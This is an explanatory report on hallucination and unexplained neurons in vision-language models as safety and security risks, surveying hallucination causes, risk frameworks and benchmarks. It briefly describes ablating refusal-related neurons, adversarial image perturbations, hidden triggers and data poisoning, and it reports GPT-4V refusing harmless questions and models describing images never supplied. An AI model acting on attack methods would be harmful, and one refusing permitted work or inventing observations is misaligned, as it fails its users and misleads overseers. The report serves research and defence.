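# Hallucination and Unexplained Neurons in Vision-Language Models as Security Concerns

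## How vision-language models work, and what hallucination, explanation and security mean

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. VLMs are the most studied kind of multimodal large language model, and many papers use that longer name for them. *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Lan and colleagues, 2024) lists medical diagnosis, autonomous driving and virtual assistants among their uses.

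VLMs sometimes describe things that are not in the image, an error called visual hallucination. Nobody can fully say which internal computations produced a given answer, because those computations use billions of numbers that were learned in training rather than chosen by engineers. Surveys and official frameworks increasingly list both properties as risks to safety or security, though some researchers regard hallucination as only a reliability problem.

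Much of that disagreement is about what the terms mean, so it helps to apply each one to the same picture. The picture, a snapshot of a kitchen, shows a refrigerator, a table with a bowl of red bananas, a cat under the table, and an old chair that has lost one of its four legs and leans against the wall. One gas ring on the stove is burning, and there is no microwave.

### From picture to answer

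When a user uploads the snapshot and asks what is in the room, the image encoder processes the picture first. The encoder is a neural network, usually trained beforehand on captioned pictures. It divides the picture into a grid of small squares called patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers that records what is in the square and something about its surroundings. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model popular with researchers, a picture of 336 by 336 pixels becomes a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). Google's open model Gemma 3 takes a larger picture and compresses it more. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the model divides a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 vectors. Each vector represents a square 56 pixels wide, which could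 hold the whole flame of the gas ring in the kitchen snapshot.

A language model that has learned only from text cannot use these vectors directly, so a much smaller component, the projection, translates them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, who built the original LLaVA, did this with a single matrix multiplication:

H = W · Z

Z holds the encoder's vectors, W is a table of numbers that training adjusts, and H holds the results, which have the same length as the vectors that the language model uses for words. Later designs are more elaborate. In Qwen3-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a small two-layer network merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), features from three depths of the encoder also go directly into the first three layers of the language model, to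 preserve both fine and coarse detail.

From this point, the model treats a piece of a picture much like a piece of text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the previous Qwen generation places patch vectors in the model's context just as it places word vectors. A few models skip the separate encoder. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Fuyu-8B, which projects the raw pixels of each patch.

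The projection that connects an image encoder to a language model can be much smaller than either. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to an image encoder with about 400 million. They trained only the projection between them, which has 50 million parameters.

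The picture's tokens come first in the sequence and the question follows. In most current VLMs each position can draw only on earlier positions. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, point out a consequence: the model processes the picture's tokens with no influence from the question. It then produces the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Liu and colleagues write the probability of a whole answer as a product, which comes to this:

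p(answer | image, question) = p(x₁ | image, question) × p(x₂ | image, question, x₁) × p(x₃ | image, question, x₁, x₂) × …

Each x is one token of the answer. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats the computation with the longer text. Training raises the probability of the tokens in a reference answer, whether the model predicted them from the picture or guessed them from what kitchens usually contain.

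### Neurons, and what researchers do to them

The encoder and the language model both consist of layers, each containing thousands of neurons. For each piece of input, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a simple non-linear function to it. The result is a single number called the neuron's activation. On the kitchen snapshot, one neuron might have a high activation at the patches that show fur and an activation near zero elsewhere, so an observer might call it a fur neuron. The observer would still have to check whether that label is right and, separately, whether the neuron contributes to the word "cat" appearing in the answer. Nobody has done both for every neuron in any large model.

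Researchers intervene on neurons to test whether they affect the output, because watching activations alone cannot show this. Ablation means switching off a neuron or a group of neurons to see how the output changes. If "cat" disappears from the description when a neuron thought to respond to fur is off, that neuron affected the output, at least for this picture. Steering means raising or lowering activations while the model runs to change its output. Raising the same neuron's activation might add a cat to the description of an empty room. Some researchers apply both techniques to the units of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations in a form that is easier to interpret.

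These interventions can affect safety because of how developers teach models to refuse. After its initial training, a model will continue almost any text, including a recipe for poison. Developers then train it on example requests paired with the responses they want. They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Bai and colleagues describe as using a preference model, trained on human rankings, to supply the reward. Refusal training is the part of this process that deals with dangerous requests, and it adjusts the same weights that the model uses for everything else. Companies can also put filters around the model, but the model's own refusals depend on its activations, as its other outputs do, and anyone with access to its internals can search for the neurons behind them.

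### What counts as a visual hallucination

A visual hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. Four types cover most of what researchers test.

| Type | In the kitchen | Hallucinated statement |
|---|---|---|
| Invented object | There is no microwave | "A microwave stands beside the refrigerator" |
| Wrong attribute | The bananas are red | "A bowl of yellow bananas" |
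| Wrong relation | The cat is under the table | "A cat is sitting on the table" |
| Wrong count | The chair has three legs | "The chair has four legs" |

Surveys classify hallucinations differently. Bai and colleagues treat counting errors as attribute errors, whereas Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, put the number of objects at the same level as their identity. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a hallucination-detection competition that used newer categories, including invention, mischaracterization and misread text. Entrants had to mark the exact characters in a response that were false. Two studies that report a rate of "object hallucination" may therefore have counted different kinds of errors.

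Chen and colleagues also count as hallucinations statements that contradict established knowledge, such as identifying the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids or describing lungs with COVID-19 as healthy on an X-ray. The line between contradicting knowledge and contradicting the image is not sharp, since a radiologist would say that the X-ray itself shows the disease. The most extreme case is the mirage, in which a model confidently describes an image that nobody supplied.

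These definitions of hallucination don't cover omissions. An answer that leaves out the burning gas ring contains no false statement. Bai and colleagues explain that studies of object hallucination mostly ignore missing objects because human judges mind them less than invented ones. That may be reasonable for captions, but it leaves a gap in a safety assessment, because failing to mention the flame is among the mistakes about this kitchen most likely to get someone burned.

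### Why it happens

Compressing a picture into 256 vectors may cause some errors, because a detail such as a missing chair leg could be lost before it reaches the language model. Veikherman and colleagues tested how often this is the problem by asking two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, they used a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a particular fact out of a model's activations, to check whether the right answer was recoverable from the model's own representation of the picture. It was recoverable in an estimated 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

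A probe can itself be wrong, so they also derived a floor for the true share. They added noise to the object in question and measured how often the probe then found nothing:

share of errors with evidence present ≥ 1 − (rate of finding nothing, original picture) / (rate of finding nothing, noisy picture)

The lower bound, 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen, holds if the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is absent as when noise obscures it. In a further check, increasing the models' attention to the relevant part of the picture corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. This difference is expected if the diagnosis is right, though most of the errors remained. Both models are small, and colour, material and shape are fairly easy to see. The split might be different for small print or a distant traffic sign.

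When a model has the right information but still gives the wrong answer, the usual explanation is that the information was outweighed by the language prior, which is what the model expects from text alone. Bai and colleagues observe that the language model is usually far larger and stronger than the vision model. Shown a red banana, a VLM may still answer "yellow". Shown a refrigerator and asked whether there is a microwave, it is prone to say yes, because the two often appear together in the training data. In *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024) found this co-occurrence effect in three open models tested with video and sound. The more often two things had appeared together in captions, the more likely the models were to falsely report one when only the other was present.

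Results from Lee and colleagues give some idea of how well a model can answer questions about images from expectation alone. Their GLM-5.2 system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with images, and 42.3% when the images were removed. Random guessing would score 12.2%.

Counting is a cleaner test because a familiar object has a usual number of parts. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in one count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen VLMs averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Of the wrong answers, 77% gave exactly the usual number, whereas the errors would have varied more if the models simply couldn't count. The models did worse when a part was removed than when one was added. They gave the usual count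 for 64 to 67% of the pictures with a part missing, so the kitchen chair is a hard case. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a steeper fall for five leading models of the time, from 100% on familiar pictures to 17.05% on altered ones.

The trigger for this expectation is less clear than the term "language prior" suggests. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, almost nothing changed. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. So recognising the subject in the picture seems to be enough to trigger the expectation. They conclude that the knowledge must come from the vision side, but the experiment only identifies a trigger, and the model could still have learned the usual count from text. Vo and colleagues found that writing the subject's name into the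 altered picture lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points, which suggests that text also plays a part.

Training data also introduces errors. Captions from the web are often wrong or irrelevant, and many of the cleaner ones are written by other models. Liu and colleagues built their 158,000 training examples by giving a text-only version of GPT-4 the captions of photographs and the coordinates of the objects in them. GPT-4 then wrote questions and answers as if it could see the photographs, and LLaVA was trained to imitate any details it made up. The use of model-generated data has grown since. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes captions rewritten by an earlier Qwen model, and about 30 million samples for reading text in images that no human annotator labelled. Guo and colleagues warn that errors remain after such data is cleaned and that models trained on it reproduce them. Bai and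 colleagues also note that training conversations rarely contain questions whose right answer is "no", so models lean towards "yes".

It is still unclear whether more detailed captions help. Bai and colleagues report two opposing views. One is that training text leaves out too much, especially positions and background objects. The other is that it contains more detail than the encoder can resolve, so the model learns to supply details it cannot detect in the image.

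The last main cause follows from the product formula above. Each token depends on the tokens before it, whether or not those are true. If the first sentence of a description wrongly puts a microwave in the kitchen, a later sentence may well say what is on top of it. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*. They asked models 4,973 questions twice, once alone and once after a conversation containing a false description of the picture. When they asked for short answers, every open model they tested lost at least 31 percentage points of accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 fell from 71.2% to 15.0%, while OpenAI's GPT-4V fell only from 60.5% to 52.0%. The effect therefore varied between models, and all of these models are now old. The test was also somewhat artificial,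 because ChatGPT had written the false descriptions. But in a preliminary trial with falsehoods the models had produced themselves, more than 59% of their answers to questions they could otherwise get right repeated the falsehood. Bai and colleagues cite a related finding that attention to the image weakens as the text grows longer.

### Explanations, and whether they are faithful

Suppose a model says that a chair in a photo has four legs, and the user asks how it knows. It replies, "I counted the legs visible in the photo." The model generates this explanation for the user token by token, just as it generated the first answer, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation matches the computation that produced "four". Given what Alzahrani and colleagues found, the model more likely recalled the number than counted the legs.

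An explanation of the mechanism describes which neurons were active, which layers carried the information, and how the answer changes when parts of the model are disabled (ablation). Engineers want this kind of explanation, but it is mostly not what a user wants when asking the model to describe a kitchen.

Either kind of explanation can be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually caused the output, but technical vocabulary does not guarantee this. Lee and colleagues ran into the problem with a photograph of a dog on grass. They first used a logit lens, which reads the activations at each layer as if they belonged to the final layer and lists the words they favour. "Dog" was the top word for the dog's patches only in the middle layers, suggesting that the language model had built up the concept gradually. They then used a Jacobian lens, which also accounts, approximately, for what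 the remaining layers will do to the activations. With this lens, "dog" was the top word for the same patches from layer 12 of 78, suggesting that the concept was already formed when it arrived from the image side.

Both accounts describe mechanisms, but they disagree about where in the model the processing happens. Lee and colleagues favour the second and support it with an independent check. A simple classifier on the connector's output already separated the object from its background with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and all the later layers added at most 0.03. This is good evidence that the information is present early, but it doesn't show that the model uses it there. The errors in *Encoded but Unused* show that a model can hold the right information and still answer wrongly.

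### Reliability, safety and security

How often a model makes errors such as calling the red bananas yellow is a question of reliability. Such errors usually do no harm. But if a blind user photographs the same kitchen before leaving the house, asks whether the stove is off, and is wrongly told that it is, the error does harm and is a failure of safety. It becomes a matter of security only if somebody wants the model to give the wrong answer. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) follows the traditional engineering distinction, in which safety is protection from unintentional harm and security is protection from deliberate harm.

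An adversary can cause an error, for example by adding an adversarial perturbation, a small deliberate change to the photograph, often invisible to people, that makes the model report the ring as off. An adversary can also exploit an error the model already makes, without tampering with the model or the file. The models that Vo and colleagues tested tended to overlook a fourth stripe on the three-striped Adidas logo. A seller of counterfeit shoes who learns that an online marketplace screens its listings with such a model might exploit this error by listing shoes with four stripes.

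The International AI Safety Report is an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The press release for its 2026 edition, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, says that hallucinations "have become less common". This is good for reliability, and probably for safety too, unless people respond by checking less. But it doesn't show much about security, because an error that turns up once in ten thousand ordinary photographs is still a weakness if an attacker can produce it on demand.

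### Harmful error and harmful compliance

"Harmful output" covers two different events. A harmful error is a false output that leads to injury, loss or a wrong action when someone or something relies on it, as in the stove example. Zhong and colleagues give another example, in which a model guiding a visually impaired person builds on its own earlier mistake and wrongly advises them to cross a street. Harmful compliance means answering a dangerous request that the model was trained to refuse. For example, a user might attach the kitchen snapshot and ask which of the products under the sink would make a toxic gas. A hallucinated recipe that does not work could well do less damage here than a correct answer.

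The International AI Safety Report puts malicious use in one category of risk and malfunctions due to unreliability in another, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

Harmful error and harmful compliance require different evidence. To study harmful error, a researcher needs pictures whose contents are known and some account of who acts on the model's answers. To study harmful compliance, the researcher needs dangerous requests and a count of refusals, and the image may hardly matter. Refusals can also distort measures of error. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-4V declined around 12% of their harmless visual questions when these came without a misleading conversation, apparently because of its strict safety rules, and this probably lowered its accuracy score. If an experiment switches off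 a group of neurons and finds fewer refusals, it has measured compliance. Researchers would need a separate test with pictures to learn whether the change also affects what the model reports seeing, such as a microwave in a kitchen.

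## Why standards bodies and surveys list hallucination and opacity as risks

Official lists of AI risks often put hallucination and opacity beside deliberate attacks, even though a model can misdescribe an image without anyone attacking it. These lists record what experts think deserves attention, and few include figures on how often each risk has caused harm. IBM's risk catalogue, for example, has a page on hallucination, which it links to "confabulation", the name that the US standards agency NIST uses for a related risk. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), a paper by the catalogue's developers, states that people had begun to identify AI risks faster than anyone could measure or understand them.

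### China's frameworks

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its first list of risks in September 2024 in the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*. The framework separates risks inherent in the technology from risks that arise when people apply it. Six of the inherent risks come from models and algorithms. The last column of this table is an inference from TC260's reasons, since the committee does not sort the risks that way.

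| Risk | TC260's reason for listing it | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Complex internal workings make outputs unpredictable and untraceable | No |
| Bias | Developers' prejudices and poor data lead to discriminatory outputs | No |
| Robustness | Changing conditions or malicious interference cause wrong decisions | Not always |
| Theft and tampering | Someone steals or alters the model, or plants a hidden trigger in it | Yes |
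| Unreliable output | The model hallucinates and presents untruths as fact | No |
| Adversarial attack | Someone crafts inputs that mislead the model | Yes |

Poor explainability is listed mostly because of what happens after something goes wrong. If nobody can trace an output to its origin, developers will struggle to correct the fault quickly or establish who is accountable. Hallucination is listed because it misleads people. In a later passage on applications, TC260 warns more concretely that hallucinations and wrong decisions in fields such as self-driving and medical diagnosis threaten people's safety and property.

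TC260's framework asks developers to keep improving explainability, with explanations that accurately reflect how a system produced its output. That part of the framework has no equivalent measure for hallucination. The closest measures are truthful training data and, under a separate heading about influence on people's beliefs, technical means of identifying untruthful outputs.

Version 2.0, published in September 2025, kept the framework's overall structure, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European standards project in China. TC260 added a category for wider social effects, such as job losses and energy use, and five grades of risk based on a system's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use. Under this scheme, the same VLM would presumably get a lower grade for captioning holiday photographs than for reading X-rays. The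 new version still lists hallucinated outputs as a risk and explainability as a technical measure, according to Geopolitechs' commentary *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports that the preface cites unexpectedly fast progress in reasoning models and small open models as the reason for the update, and that the main new principle concerns loss of human control. Hallucination and opacity did not prompt the update.

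TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) has the same three broad categories as version 2.0. Its preface states that AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that risks in cyberspace are spreading into the physical world. This bears on hallucination because a false description matters more when software acts on it before anyone has read it.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, so a list that mixes accidents with attacks is less odd in Chinese than in English. TC260 translates the word as "security" in its own name and as "safety" in the framework's title. The framework is therefore weak evidence that Chinese experts consider hallucination a security problem in the narrower English sense, which requires an adversary.

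It is better evidence of what a large group of specialists worries about. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, trace version 2.0 to a coalition of regulators, research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. They note that it is not binding and covers nearly thirty risks, and that it is unclear how the Communist Party ranks them.

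CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, runs a safety benchmark. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the benchmark's May 2025 update gave results only for hallucination. This may reflect the institute's concern about hallucination, or just that hallucination is easier to measure than most of the other risks.

### OWASP's "core vulnerability"

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, includes misinformation in its 2025 top ten for applications built on language models. The entry, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, calls misinformation "a core vulnerability" and hallucination one of its major causes. It also covers errors from biased or incomplete data, and warns that people make the damage worse by relying on answers they have not checked.

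Two of OWASP's scenarios show why the classification is hard. In one, attackers question popular coding assistants to find names of software packages that the assistants often invent. The attackers then publish malicious packages under those names and wait for developers to install them on an assistant's advice. In the other, a company offers a medical diagnosis chatbot that is not accurate enough, which harms patients, and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP lists both as attack scenarios, though it notes that the medical one needs no malicious attacker.

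Engineers would usually call the medical case a failure of safety and only the coding case a failure of security. OWASP can treat them alike because it counts legal liability and reputational damage, as well as security breaches, among the consequences of a vulnerability. That makes sense for a company deciding what to guard against, but it doesn't show that attackers can exploit hallucinations in general. None of the entry's examples involves an image. The closest visual parallel to the invented packages is the case of the counterfeiter who knows that a marketplace's model overlooks a fourth stripe on a shoe.

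### The case for calling it a reliability problem

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, writing that hallucination is "mainly a reliability issue rather than a security issue involving active attackers". They make this point in reviewing models that handle a single type of input, but the same reasoning applies to a VLM that describes a microwave that isn't in the image because kitchens usually have one.

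Calling hallucination a security problem can affect who is asked to fix it. If an error comes from noisy training data or a strong language prior, engineers can reduce it with cleaner data, different training and checks on the output, the remedies that Li and colleagues list. Security teams have other skills, such as restricting access and detecting intruders, and may be the wrong people to fix it. The security label would also exclude very little if it covered every error that someone could conceivably exploit. A misprint in a bus timetable could help a thief who knows that passengers will be waiting on an empty street, yet nobody would call it a security vulnerability.

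Earlier surveys mostly left hallucination out. Li and colleagues compare seven surveys on the safety and security of multimodal models and mark only one as covering it. Two of the other six deal only with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals, so hallucination was outside their scope. The omission is more significant in the remaining four, which cover more than jailbreaks.

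Li and colleagues list hallucination as one of four threats, alongside adversarial attacks, data poisoning and jailbreaks. It fits awkwardly with the other three, because their table of threats marks what each attack exploits but has only dashes for the seven papers about errors that arise naturally.

The surveys include hallucination because they sort threats by where in the model something goes wrong, and at each point the failure can be accidental or deliberate. A low-resolution picture can hide a small object from the image encoder, and an adversarial perturbation can distort the encoder's output. The features of a medical scan may align with the wrong clinical concept by themselves, or an attacker may push an image's features towards a chosen concept. When the model combines picture and text, the language prior can override the picture without any attack, or an attacker can split a hidden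 trigger between the two so that each half looks harmless. Someone defending a VLM would have to study the same weak points in either case, so it is reasonable for a survey of threats to cover hallucination, even though not every accidental error is a security failure.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Data Security in Large Language Models*, a survey of text models, treat hallucination as a security issue for a different reason. They grant that researchers often discuss it as model behaviour, but include it because noisy, incomplete or contaminated training data can cause it. This argument is weaker. An adversary may well have contaminated the data, and the survey mentions attacks that degraded a model's medical answers by poisoning as little as 0.001% of its training tokens, but noise and gaps are ordinary quality problems. They themselves describe the focus of an earlier survey as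 "hallucination reliability" in their table of related work. Their survey also can't show that the field agrees with them, because they searched for papers that mentioned security, which would have missed most work that treats hallucination purely as a reliability problem.

An error that no attacker caused can still be a security vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities in ordinary software begin as a programmer's mistake. A program that crashes when a file name is too long is unreliable, but if somebody can write a file name that makes the program run their own code, the same mistake is a security vulnerability. Whether a hallucination is a security concern likewise depends on whether an adversary can exploit it, which varies by error and application.

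### The argument, premise by premise

No single one of these sources sets out the whole case for treating hallucination and opacity as security risks, but their reasons fit together into an argument with four premises:

1. VLMs state false things about images.
2. People or software act on those statements.
3. An adversary can trigger the false statements, or predict them.
4. Developers cannot inspect the models well enough to catch the errors first.

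If all four hold for some application, then hallucination is a security risk there. Opacity supports some of the premises much better than others.

Opacity is not evidence that models make false statements. Alzahrani and colleagues compared VLMs' answers with pictures of altered rabbits and showed that the models miscount the ears, but a perfectly transparent model could make the same mistakes. The premise that models make false statements is the best supported of the four.

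Whether anyone acts on a false statement depends on the application. A person asking about a kitchen snapshot may do nothing with the answer, whereas an automated system that screens marketplace listings acts on every answer. Opacity slightly increases the chance that people act on a false statement, because they cannot see what an answer is based on and the model's own explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. But people also trust these systems because the answers sound confident, and anyone who can see the photograph can check the answer without understanding the model's neurons.

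An attacker needs only access to the model and some patience to predict an error, as the invented package names show. Triggering one usually takes an optimisation procedure, which keeps adjusting an image until the model gives the output the attacker wants. Li and colleagues cite studies in which perturbed images made models produce text the attacker had specified. An attacker with a copy of the model's weights can calculate how to change each pixel without knowing what any neuron represents. Opacity therefore does not stop attackers, but it is a problem for defenders, who want to know why a perturbation works and whether others like it exist.

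Opacity matters most to the claim that developers cannot catch the errors first, although they can inspect a model to some degree. The probes that Veikherman and colleagues used often found the right answer inside a model that gave a wrong one, so a monitor could in principle flag such conflicts. But each probe detects a particular kind of fact, and a photograph contains more facts than anyone could list in advance.

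Experts disagree about how much this matters in practice. Li and colleagues want defences that intervene inside the model, because some threats arise where the model aligns or combines images and text, and input and output filters can miss them. OWASP recommends eight remedies, none of which requires examining the model's activations. They include retrieval from trusted databases, human fact-checking and clear labels on AI-generated content.

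### Whether testing is enough

One objection to treating opacity as a risk, suggested by OWASP's remedies, is that people safely use many things nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out its main mechanism, and hospitals hire radiologists based on exams and experience, without needing to know how their brains work. If trials and track records are enough in those cases, they might be enough for VLMs.

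For accidental errors, this is largely right. Suppose testers show a model *n* photographs, chosen at random from the kind it will meet in use, and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Error rates that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time are implausible, which leaves approximately:

p ≤ 3 / n

If a model made no mistakes on ten thousand photographs, testers could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 0.03%. They would need to know what is in each photograph, but not how the model works. They would have to test again if people started using the model for something else.

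The calculation no longer applies when an adversary chooses the photograph. Reliability depends on an average, and security depends on the worst case within the attacker's reach:

reliability: average of error(x) over the pictures x that ordinary users supply

security: maximum of error(x) over the pictures x that an attacker can supply

Here error(x) is 1 if the model gets picture x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, so the average error can be close to 0 while the maximum is 1. A 336 by 336 pixel colour picture contains 338,688 values that an attacker could alter, so random testing will cover almost none of the possibilities. Aspirin doesn't have this problem because a patient's body, unlike an attacker, doesn't search for a dose that the trials missed.

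This shows that ordinary testing is not enough against an adversary. It doesn't yet show that developers have to understand the model, because they can also test it the way an attacker would. Li and colleagues complain that researchers evaluate many defences against a fixed set of attacks, without considering adversaries who adapt, and that there are too many possibilities to explore by hand. They propose AI agents that search for new attacks automatically. This is better testing, and it could work on an opaque model. A company can also limit the damage from a wrong answer, for instance by having a person check any listing the model approves for an expensive brand.

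How much testing helps a developer depends on the type of error. Predictable errors are easier to test for, since a developer can ask the model about package names or four-striped shoes before any attacker does. A search for perturbations that cause errors is less reassuring when it finds nothing, because a different method might find one later. A sufficiently good account of the model's internals could give developers a reason to believe that none exist, but nobody can yet provide such an account for a large VLM.

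Testing also does not resolve TC260's original complaint. If a model's output leads a blind user to believe the stove is off and a fire follows, investigators will not be able to learn from the model's good test scores why it failed to detect the flame, or whether retraining has removed the cause.

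## Tests of how often models describe things that are not there

Researchers were measuring visual hallucination before chatbots could accept pictures. The first tests counted the objects a model named that weren't in the picture. Recent tests remove the picture and count how often the model describes it anyway. Unlike the older tests, they can detect when a model gives the right answer about a picture without using it.

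### Counting absent objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced the oldest common measure, CHAIR, in 2018 for systems that wrote one-sentence captions. CHAIR is the share of the named objects that are absent:

CHAIR = objects named but absent / all objects named

Suppose a model says the kitchen snapshot contains a refrigerator, a table, a cat, a microwave and a toaster. The kitchen has no microwave or toaster, so two of the five objects are absent and the model scores 2/5, or 0.4, where a lower score is better.

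A program counts invented objects by matching the words of the caption against a list of 80 kinds of object that annotators had marked in the photographs. It counts an invented microwave as an error but misses an invented kettle, because kettles aren't on the list. It also misses wrong colours, positions and numbers. A model can improve its score by naming fewer things. For a photograph that includes a cat, the caption "a cat" would get a perfect 0, though it would be little use to a blind person asking about the stove.

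POPE, a test from 2023, removes the advantage of short answers by asking yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a microwave in the image?" Half the questions are about objects in the picture and half are about objects that are not, so a model that always answers "yes" gets half of them right.

Papers often report a second POPE score, called F1, which is more forgiving of that model. F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"):

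F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model that always says yes has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. The table compares it with two other hypothetical models.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 50% | 0.67 | 100% |
| Always says no | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Right on 70% of each kind of question | 70% | 0.70 | 50% |

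A model that answers without using the picture scores almost as high on F1 as one that is right 70% of the time, so POPE also reports the share of "yes" answers. Several of the first models tested answered yes more than 95% of the time, a bias that Bai and colleagues attribute to training data.

The absent objects are of three kinds, which differ in difficulty. Some are chosen at random, some are common across the whole collection of photographs, and some often appear with things that are in the picture. Random objects are the easiest because a model could beat chance without seeing the picture, by saying yes to chairs and no to giraffes. Asking about a microwave in a picture of a kitchen without one is a harder test.

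Models soon did well on POPE. LLaVA-1.5 had an F1 of about 0.86 in 2023, but its accuracy fell to 15.0% in Zhong and colleagues' test when the preceding conversation contained a false description of the picture. Its ability to answer correctly about single objects evidently didn't prevent these errors.

Two benchmarks from 2024 use harder questions. VHTest has 1,200 test cases covering eight kinds of error, including errors about shape, size, orientation and text. It starts with pictures likely to confuse models and uses an image generator to make more like them. GPT-4V and two open models failed on a large fraction of the cases. HALLUCINOGEN asks the model to locate or reason about an absent object, rather than asking directly whether the object is there. The question therefore presupposes the object, and all eight models tested were prone to accept that presupposition. Both benchmarks select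 for difficulty, so their failure rates are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use.

### Taking the picture away

In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that presuppose an image and sent them to leading models with no image attached. The questions covered 20 categories, with ten in each, from chest X-rays and bird photographs to circuit diagrams and handwritten notes. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and a sensible reply would point out that there is no X-ray.

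The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave confident answers over 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues then told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a kind of instruction common in benchmark testing, and the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most of them.

The answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro supplied a Texas licence plate number and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both with textbook details. The disagreement confirms that the details were made up, but a user who saw only one answer would not have this warning.

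Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage effect" for cases where a model answers as if it had seen an image that was never provided. They distinguish this from hallucination, where the model adds a false detail to a real image. A mirage answer can still happen to be right: if someone asks whether there is a refrigerator in their kitchen photo but forgets to attach it, the model may correctly say yes. CHAIR and POPE would both count that answer as a success.

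The researchers counted mirages more broadly than they defined them. GPT-5 judged whether each answer mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty, and every answer that did neither counted as a mirage, whether or not it described anything visual. Some questions, such as one about the phase of the moon, could be read as general questions, so the researchers added "Answer based on the image", which also implies that an image exists. Each category had ten questions, so the rate for any one model in any one category is rough. These limitations probably do not fully account for an average above 60%, particularly given examples as clear as the licence plate.

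The researchers tested the models through the programming interfaces that software developers use. They found that the companies' own chat products pointed out the missing image more often, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question made the chat products describe an image that wasn't there about as often as the models did through the programming interfaces. An application might well add such a line automatically, and the line would remain even if the upload failed.

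### Invented diagnoses

To test what models invent about medical images, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe an image and give a final diagnosis, again with no image attached. They repeated the request 200 times for each of five kinds of image: a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most common single answers, but diseases combined were far more common. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours.

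A person chosen at random probably has none of these conditions, so in that sense the model is biased towards disease. But people who ask for a diagnosis are more likely to be ill, and most medical images that get published and discussed show something wrong. The model may have reproduced that pattern. The experiment tested only one model, which was told that there was an attachment. Testing the same model on real images of healthy people would show whether the bias persists when there is something to look at.

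Models can also invent normal findings. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about a chest X-ray that didn't exist, it produced a report in the standard radiological format, concluding that there was no acute abnormality. Doctors have less reason to recheck a normal result than a false alarm, which would usually lead them to look again and perhaps discover that the file was missing.

### How much of a score depends on the picture

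If models answer without pictures, some of their success on picture tests may have nothing to do with vision. Asadi and colleagues measured this with a ratio that they call the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

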